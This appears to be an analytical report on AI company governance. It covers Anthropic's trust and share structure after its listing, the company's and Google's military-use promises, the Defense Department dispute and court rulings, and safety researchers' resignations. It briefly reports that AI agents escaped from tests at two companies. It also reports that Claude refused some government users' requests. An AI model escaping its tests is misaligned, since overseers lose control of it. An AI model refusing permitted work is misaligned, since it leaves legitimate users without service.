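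The trustees would therefore have to persuade the directors, who must use their own judgment rather than follow the trust's instructions. If the three directors whom the trust was free to choose want the tests and the three elected by shareholders don't, the seventh director decides. If the seventh seat were empty and the chief executive could still break ties, management would win. Delaware law would very likely protect the board whichever way it voted.

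If the seventh director sides with management, the trust would gain nothing by replacing its own three directors, because they already support the tests. It would need the nominating committee's consent to remove the seventh director, and the founders could refuse. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley told Ortutay that trustees who dislike a decision would have to replace directors, and might not manage to replace most of them.

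The same rule protects a seventh director who sides with the trustees, because the founders can't replace that person without the trust. Whoever holds the seat when a dispute begins will probably keep it until the dispute ends. The founders and trustees therefore settle much of the outcome when they agree on a candidate, before a dispute over a particular model begins.

If the board votes four to three for the tests, the founders could accept the delay or try to abolish the trust. NPR reports that abolishing it would require the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, so a single founder could save it. If each founder independently had a 90 percent chance of wanting to abolish the trust, the chance of all seven agreeing would be only about 48 percent. But the founders have worked together for years and would talk to each other, so the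 real chance could be much higher.

The shareholder vote might be a weaker obstacle. If the founders' special share counts in that vote, their 50.1 percent is enough. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard legal scholar, told NPR that founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" in a fight over whether to delay a model. Mowshowitz also thinks the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' help. Both descriptions suggest that the founders would need some votes besides their own, which they could probably get from colleagues whose wealth depends on the share price.

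Abolishing the trust would be a slow way to stop a three-month delay. A listed company usually needs weeks to arrange a shareholder vote, and the founders might then still have to replace the directors who had voted for the tests. They would also have to explain to customers and regulators why they had abolished a safeguard the first time it constrained them. The bigger danger is that the trustees give in because they expect to lose, and then outsiders would never know there had been a dispute.

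The four directors could even dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. They would then face the same threat of staff leaving that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Amodei and the other founders would also still have three directors and most of the shareholder votes, which Sam Altman did not have.

The trustees can also put public pressure on Anthropic. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* ends with a commentary from the trust, and the trustees could use a future one to object to a decision, or they could resign. Either could hurt a company that markets itself on safety. But the report comes out only once a year, and the model in this example would have reached customers long before the next edition.

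There is no public record of the trust using any of these powers to make Anthropic take a loss, so the trust is untested by the standard in the first section.

### What the founders' votes protect against

The founders' votes protect the company from outside shareholders, so a campaign like the one a hedge fund ran against Etsy would be hard to repeat at Anthropic. A fund could buy every share on the public market and still lose a vote on general matters by 50.1 to 49.9 percent. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute the founders' votes, so Anthropic can raise money without giving investors more control.

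The prospectus warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two exceptions. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the votes of their special share are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders. The share also disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company.

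But the votes don't protect Anthropic from its founders. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth more than $20 billion, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. After giving away the 80 percent they have promised, each would still have more than $4 billion at the first day's closing price. A founder could give away nearly all of those shares and keep the same say over the special share, which would reduce the temptation to put profit first. If all seven did this, they would control most of the votes in a company in which they owned very little.

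The arrangement protects better against outside investors whom the founders distrust than against the founders themselves. As long as the founders stay committed to safety, an investor who wanted to rush a launch would have to get past both their votes and the trust. If the founders change their minds, the trust becomes the main protection inside the company, and they can block its choice for the seventh seat.

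This will change when the founders leave. According to KSL, the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, and only one group will be up for election each year. That would slow down a hostile buyer. The trust will keep its right to elect a majority, since the Class T share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company. The trustees would then have far more power than they do now, but outsiders would have no more say in choosing them.

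### The money and the suppliers who provided it

The offering totaled $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026), up from the $81 billion reported at first, because the banks that managed it used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of Class N shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. The two sales came to $119.5 billion, about $2 billion of which went to existing shareholders who sold stock.

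Some of this money had already been committed. Zinner explains that Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and that this reduced the financing Anthropic could later request from Google by the same amount. AMD's $2.5 billion also counted towards an earlier commitment. Anthropic now has that money without having to meet the original conditions.

Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing after fees and expenses, bringing its cash from $131 billion to roughly $248 billion. Three months without revenue would now use up about 7 percent of that, roughly half the share it would have used before. The listing therefore made the delay in the example easier to afford and makes it harder for management to argue that the company can't survive one.

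The suppliers' new shares carry no votes on general matters, but their contracts may matter more. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner reports that $10 billion of Google's financing was still available after the listing. If revenue targets apply to that money, a long delay could reduce Anthropic's funding as well as its sales. Broadcom's notes let Anthropic borrow at 9 percent interest to pay rent on chips, with the interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion, three months' interest would be about $0.95 billion.

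These are the "superstakeholders" that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned about, and they now hold shares as well as contracts. Zinner notes that having such rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. A supplier that did so might also reduce the value of its own shares. But the founders' 50.1 percent doesn't protect against this pressure, because Google doesn't need a shareholder vote to withhold money under a contract.

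Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $75 billion at the closing price on November 20. Kahn reports that the fund will give money to charities and may directly help people AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their jobs to it.

The gift is enormous by philanthropic standards, but it does little to keep Anthropic careful. The fund has no general voting rights and is separate from the trust. It would also have more to give away if the share price rose, so a director could cite the fund as a charitable reason for a faster launch. Bret Taylor made a similar argument about OpenAI's foundation.

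### The MisAnthropic Statement and Anthropic's defence

The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its attempt to "amass power in the name of the greater good".

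The statement has an unusually mixed group of signatories, including the legal scholars Laurence Tribe, Lawrence Lessig and Katharina Pistor, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, several Fields Medal winners and a former prime minister of Nepal. Two other signatories, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, think AI development is far too fast. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, also signed and is a leading advocate of speeding it up. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, helped found xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

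This breadth makes it hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's complaint. But people who want AI companies to stop and people who want them to go faster can't agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and the statement proposes nothing specific. Most signatories also know Anthropic only from the outside, so the length of the list adds little evidence about how the company makes decisions.

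The charges vary in strength. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it announced the change and explained its reasons, so "quietly" unfairly describes its most important retreat. The charge of self-serving lobbying needs an example. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, places its heaviest duties on large developers, including Anthropic, so it is poorly suited to keeping out small competitors.

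The charge about power is stronger. A company that thinks self-improving AI could concentrate power has given seven people a majority of its general votes for as long as enough of them stay. Anthropic can answer that outside investors would be worse guardians. That is probably true of investors who care only about money, but it doesn't explain why the founders need influence over the trust's seventh seat as well as the three they already control.

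Amodei responds to the charge of racing by arguing that someone will build the technology anyway. In an essay quoted by NPR, he says that holding back would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has therefore looked for "a middle way". At the Nasdaq ceremony, the day after the statement came out, he said that an obsession with safety had been part of Anthropic from the start, and he promised to pace development regardless of business pressure.

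The company makes a longer case in its public benefit report, which it plans to publish every year. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei says the company has made progress but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", and she offers examples. Health workers have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to respond to an Ebola outbreak, and security researchers have used it to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. These are real benefits, but customers pay for useful models, so a company that cared only about profit would have produced many of the same examples. The best reply to the critics would be a list of profitable things Anthropic chose not to do, like the one Amodei gave Nathan Calvin.

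Independent observers have defended Anthropic's structure more than its conduct. Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard paper that presents this structure as better than OpenAI's, but not as a resolution of the tension between mission and profit. The paper appeared before the listing, when a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. One advantage of this "kill switch" was that it gave investors a legal way to settle the kind of fight that OpenAI's investors and staff had settled by threatening to wreck the company.

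Critics had long objected to the same feature. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had kept the details unclear. The terms NPR describes partly address this complaint, because investors now can't abolish the trust unless every founder agrees. If all the founders do agree, an ordinary majority of shareholders is enough.

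### Whether disclosure can restrain the company

Gadinis thinks the duty to inform investors could restrain Anthropic as much as its formal structure does. He told Ortutay that many people will now ask the company questions, and that it will answer partly because securities law requires it to and partly because it wants investors' trust.

The listing has already produced some evidence for this. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed a public prospectus that explained who elects which directors and when the founders' votes expire. It also disclosed, in an amendment to the prospectus, that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. Outsiders had long asked for details of the trust, and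 Anthropic provided many of them only when it wanted to sell shares.

Disclosure rules work less well when a company can satisfy them with general warnings. Anthropic told investors that it can't be sure its safeguards "will prove adequate" or that it will correctly identify which abilities require restrictions, but a reckless developer could publish the same warnings. Readers would learn more from specific test results, or from how many times the company delayed a model and what each delay cost.

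Tallarita told NPR that if Anthropic, as a public company, makes a decision that is good for safety but bad for profit, its share price will react and investors will have reason to exert pressure. For example, if a test showed that a new model might help someone build a weapon and Anthropic announced this plainly, investors would expect a delay and some would sell. Managers therefore have a reason to describe the result in milder terms. The founders can ignore angry shareholders in a vote, but a fall in the share price would still reduce the value of their employees' shares.

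Gadinis and Tallarita could both be right, since disclosure makes lying riskier but also gives a company more to lose by being candid. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models 11 days after the listing, which at least shows that it can announce news that is bad for its sales, although it had plenty of cash at the time.

In *Berkeley Law professor*, an article for Fortune, Gadinis (2026) doesn't rely on disclosure alone and argues that "Anthropic’s mission needs machinery". Securities law provides some of that machinery, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about something important to its value. If investors learned that Anthropic had exaggerated its safeguards and the shares fell by 5 percent, shareholders would lose about $88 billion on paper. Even a small fraction of that in damages would far exceed the $1 million that California can seek for a violation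 of SB 53. But the money would go to investors, and people the model had harmed would have to bring their own cases.

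## Promises on military use at Google and Anthropic

Anthropic lost a major customer, the US Defense Department, over a clause in its military contracts. In February 2026 the company refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. Google made a broader promise about weapons in 2018 and dropped it in 2025.

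### DeepMind's conditions of sale

DeepMind's founders set conditions when they sold their London laboratory to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. They asked for the independent ethics board that Tallarita mentions and for a ban on using DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's co-founder and chief executive, confirmed both conditions in a 2015 interview.

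The ethics board reportedly met only once, in 2015. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. According to The Wall Street Journal, Google ended the talks in 2021, and a council made up mostly of Google executives reviewed the ethics of DeepMind's work instead. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain.

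By the standard in the first section, Google overrode the independent board. DeepMind's founders had little leverage because they had already sold the company, the full terms were secret, and anyone inside DeepMind who complained of a breach would have been accusing their own employer. They could have resigned, as Anthropic's founders did from OpenAI, but they would have left their technology behind.

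### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. When Google's part in it became public in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

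Google gave up little money by leaving. Managers had told staff the contract was worth $9 million, though leaked emails showed they expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Even the larger figure was about 0.2 percent of the $137 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in that year.

Within a week Google published its AI Principles. It promised not to build weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" to people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. It said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

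That October, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Defense Department cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which the department later cancelled. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so the withdrawal is only weak evidence that the pledge held.

In February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. Hassabis, who had asked for the ban on military use in 2014, explained the change with James Manyika, another senior executive. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should win it. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight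 and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The argument has some merit, because a country whose best AI companies refuse to help its army could fall behind one whose companies must help. But the old principles already allowed Google to work with armed forces. Competition between countries might justify a narrower ban on weapons, but Google didn't explain why it needed to remove the ban. By the standard in the first section, Google revised the safeguard.

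Google has since become a major supplier of AI to the US military. In July 2025 Google and three other developers each signed an agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. That December its Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let the department use its AI on classified systems for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

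More than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse classified work. About 200 people at DeepMind had signed a similar letter in 2024, calling on Google to drop its military contracts. Neither letter achieved what the 2018 letter did.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of Anthropic's dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had passed 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance and held one of the four $200 million agreements.

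Anthropic was willing to do military work. Its terms for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The military also used Claude in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google's employees had rejected. But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor switch it off.

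In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that existing law had not been written to address the surveillance AI made possible. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain many separate records about a person, and AI could combine such records for millions of people at once. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

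Pete Hegseth, the department's head, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might let someone sabotage government systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

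On February 26 Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have stopped Amazon and Google, which are military contractors, from selling Anthropic computing power.

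The negotiations continued anyway. Emil Michael, the official handling them, sent Amodei new contract language on March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal designation. He wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

### What OpenAI and others agreed to

OpenAI made an agreement with the department hours after the government punished Anthropic, as ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it had the same red lines as Anthropic on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It planned to uphold them by running its models only in the cloud, keeping its own safety systems, and involving employees with security clearances. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI added a sentence barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted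 that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in discrediting a competitor, and OpenAI's technical controls could in principle stop misuse that Anthropic would never have seen. But OpenAI's original terms relied heavily on existing law, which Anthropic considered inadequate protection. A contract that forbids only illegal surveillance does not prevent new kinds of surveillance that are legal.

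The department replaced Claude fairly quickly. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved off Claude, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). He said soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, though he had good reason to play down the loss.

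Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of the two uses but didn't necessarily prevent them. Whether they happen now depends on the law, the department's own rules, and any limits its other suppliers negotiated.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
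| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Decision | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |
| Afterwards | Designation cancelled, with an appeal expected | Designation in force, with a request for a rehearing |

Lin, the judge in San Francisco, provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The company had worked under the same restrictions for two years without anyone calling it a danger, and officials first raised the designation after the dispute reached the press. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, in which it complained that Anthropic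 had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that the company might tamper with Claude during a military operation. The government later conceded, however, that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind.

According to *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026), the ruling removed the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and cancelled the orders that nine agencies had issued to carry out Trump's instruction. It didn't require the department to buy anything from Anthropic.

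The appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's views on regulation. He pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. The parties had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way.

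The two judges treated some of the same events very differently. Lin found that one of the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to a software supplier, and Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection.

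The laws also differ. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" and "deny" in Section 4713 as not requiring bad intent. Under that reading, a supplier that openly enforces a restriction in its contract can count as a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception.

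Henderson's reading seems closer to the law's purpose, since the department can refuse to sign a contract with terms it doesn't want. But the majority's decision stands for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026) in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

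If the decision stands, other developers will risk being excluded from defence work if they write a safeguard into a contract. That would make such promises more expensive, whatever the developers' intentions.

### Whether a company should set limits on the military

Many people who dislike how the government treated Anthropic still think that elected officials, not a company's founders, should decide how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, argues that these decisions belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It says that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk, even if it intends no sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, also wrote that military authority does not belong to "a tech company", MeriTalk reported.

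The objection is strongest where a company could interfere with an operation in progress. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. No commander could rely on such an arrangement during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its two restrictions, but even an offer to consider exceptions would let the company decide which ones to grant.

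Anthropic replies that the department makes military decisions and the company decides only what it sells. Declining to supply a product for some purpose doesn't forbid the government from pursuing that purpose. Amodei had offered to help the department change suppliers, and it later found several. Anthropic also knows more than most about when Claude fails, because it built the model, so its warning that Claude isn't ready for autonomous weapons is partly technical advice.

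The strength of this objection depends on whether the military has alternatives. Michael admitted that the department had made a mistake by relying on one model. While it relied on Claude alone, Anthropic's terms limited what the military could do with advanced AI, at least until it could bring in a replacement. Once ChatGPT and Grok were available, those terms restricted only its use of Claude. The objection would be strong again if every frontier developer insisted on the same terms, because the companies would together be setting policy for the military.

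Voters had no part in choosing Anthropic's red lines or in the department's negotiations with its suppliers, and "all lawful uses" leaves officials free to exploit any gap in the law. Congress could settle the matter by deciding which kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons to allow. Anthropic's refusal at least made the question public before the new uses became routine.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

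The most certain loss is the rest of the two-year agreement signed in July 2025. If the department had planned to spend the full $200 million evenly, about $140 million remained at the end of February. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $14 billion that month, so the agreement was worth at most 0.7 percent of its sales a year.

The threatened loss was far larger. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing the government, but even a $2 billion loss would have been about 14 percent of its annualized revenue. More than 100 business customers expressed fear or doubt to Anthropic, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with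 the Food and Drug Administration.

The provisional ruling in March prevented the worst of this. By April, defence contractors could use Claude for everything except their work for the department. The actual loss was therefore probably well below the "multiple billions", though it must include some contractors' business as well as the $140 million. By the third quarter, Anthropic was earning revenue almost five times as fast as in February. The refusal clearly did not cripple the company, though this growth doesn't show how much more it would have earned without the dispute.

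Anthropic also gained from refusing. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, ahead of ChatGPT. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, as did 149 former judges and a group of retired military officers. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over her company's deal. The reactions of employees at rival companies suggest that refusing may help Anthropic compete for researchers, but they don't show how many people joined or stayed because of it. Even the government remained interested. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

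### Why the two promises ended differently

Favourable publicity could plausibly have replaced the $100 million a year that Anthropic stood to lose from the department, which would have taken about 420,000 new subscribers at $20 a month. Replacing $2 billion would have taken more than 8 million. The company knew that the larger loss was possible, because Hegseth had described the designation to Amodei three days before the deadline. It may have thought that he was bluffing or that a court would stop him, but a company that cared only about profit would have found the refusal a poor gamble.

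By the standard in the first section, the safeguard held. This is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer keeping a promise when it faced a serious loss.

The money at stake doesn't explain why Google acted differently from Anthropic. JEDI would have brought Google at most $1 billion a year, or about 0.7 percent of Alphabet's 2018 revenue. Anthropic's agreement represented the same share of its own revenue. Anthropic kept its promise under a much bigger threat than Google is known to have faced. Google may have expected military work to become more valuable, but it could have afforded to go without it.

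Control matters more, but only in combination with other factors. DeepMind's founders wanted the ban on military use but gave up the power to enforce it when they sold the company. Google's founders had voting control both when the company adopted its weapons pledge and when it withdrew the pledge, so they could have refused to withdraw it. At Anthropic, the people who had made the promise still ran the company, which had no public shareholders yet, and they were able to refuse.

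The form of the promise also helped Anthropic. Google's pledge depended on a technology's "principal purpose", so people could argue about whether it covered software that analyses drone footage. Google could also change the pledge at any time by editing a web page. Anthropic's prohibitions named two uses and were part of a contract, so the department needed the company's agreement to remove them. The deadline was public, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had given in.

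Anthropic's promise was also much narrower. It allowed work on Maven, which had started a revolt at Google, and it let the company accept autonomous weapons later if the technology became reliable. Anthropic deserves credit for keeping its promise, but Google's broader pledge would have excluded more business as militaries found more uses for AI.

Sincerity is harder to test, because outsiders can't know whether Hassabis changed his mind or lost an argument. But Anthropic's behaviour that week suggests that sincerity can't be the whole explanation. Its new Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to pause, took effect on February 24, the day Amodei met Hegseth. Within three days, the same leaders risked billions of dollars to keep a different promise.

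Anthropic had justified dropping the pause by arguing that less careful rivals would carry on. It could have made the same argument about military work, and OpenAI's deal would have proved it right within hours. Anthropic may have treated the two cases differently because a pause would have stopped it from building and selling better models to anyone, while refusing the department risked losing some customers but let it keep competing.

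## Employees as a check on their employers

Protests by Google's employees got the company out of Project Maven in 2018, but a similar protest against classified work failed in 2026. Employees can evidently hold a company to its promises only some of the time. Their advantage over directors, trustees and regulators is that they see test results first, so an engineer may know that a launch is unsafe weeks before anyone outside the company could find out.

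Employees also have bargaining power, because few people can do frontier AI research and rivals are eager to hire them. Many joined for the mission, and a company that abandons it may lose people it can't easily replace. But staff don't always push for caution. In their greatest show of strength, the 2023 letter at OpenAI, they brought back a chief executive the board had dismissed.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, which removes those who would have complained most effectively. Suppose 40 of a laboratory's 100 researchers are very worried about safety. If a quarter of the worried researchers and a twentieth of the others leave each year, and the laboratory hires nobody, only about 25 percent of those left after three years will be very worried,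 even though nobody has changed their mind.

### OpenAI's resignations and secrecy terms in 2024

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Two weeks later he joined Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, to do similar research.

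OpenAI dissolved his team, and there is no public sign that it gave safety research more computing power in response. On May 28, however, it announced a Safety and Security Committee, which has since formally asked for two delays. The timing suggests that the resignations played a part, but the company was also still rebuilding its board after its 2023 crisis.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

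The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI began releasing former employees from their promises and told them they would keep their shares.

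A threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out. An employee with $2 million in shares who sees a 5 percent chance of losing them for criticizing the company faces an expected loss of $100,000, and most criticism would bring the employee no financial gain.

Kokotajlo's refusal to accept a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI is probably the clearest case of one employee changing a frontier developer's behaviour, though he needed the press to do it. Dropping the ban did OpenAI almost no harm at the time, but has since exposed it to criticism. Former employees opposed its plan to end nonprofit control, and others told The New York Times how the flattering version of ChatGPT had come about. The ban would have made both much riskier.

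Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. After critics raised this on LessWrong, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged it in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws protected reports of lawbreaking when many of the risks they feared were still legal. They asked companies for four things:

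- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation for it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- a culture that lets staff discuss risks in public while protecting trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

California has since written part of the second request into law. The fourth request would give employees the most power, because they could go to the public when managers ignored them. It is also the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee could misjudge a risk and reveal information that helps a competitor or a hacker.

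### The resignations from Anthropic in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, he was proud of his work there but feared a "whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. His letter did not accuse Anthropic of any particular wrongdoing, so the company had nothing specific to correct. About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for that change since long before Sharma resigned.

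Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted far more attention. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

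Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of this while remaining at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that at AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

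Their posts are good evidence that people at Anthropic can speak openly. But if Marks is right, concern about AI is strongest among the people with the most influence, and their companies are racing anyway. A worried researcher can justify staying in the job the same way the company justifies staying in the race, by reasoning that someone less careful would take their place. Coxon asked his colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Leike could leave OpenAI for Anthropic, but someone who leaves Anthropic over safety has no obviously more careful frontier developer to join, which weakens the threat to quit.

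Within about a week of Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development should slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, notes that this agreement followed the resignation. Anthropic also promised outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

The sequence doesn't prove that Coxon caused any of this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly supported slowing down shortly before Coxon posted. AI agents had already escaped from tests at both companies, and employees across the industry had signed their petition in July. Coxon more likely sped up a change that had already begun, by making it embarrassing for executives to stay silent. The same week, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had started training a model significantly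 more powerful than its best public one, and there is no sign that Coxon's resignation interrupted the work.

### What employees' shares do to their judgment

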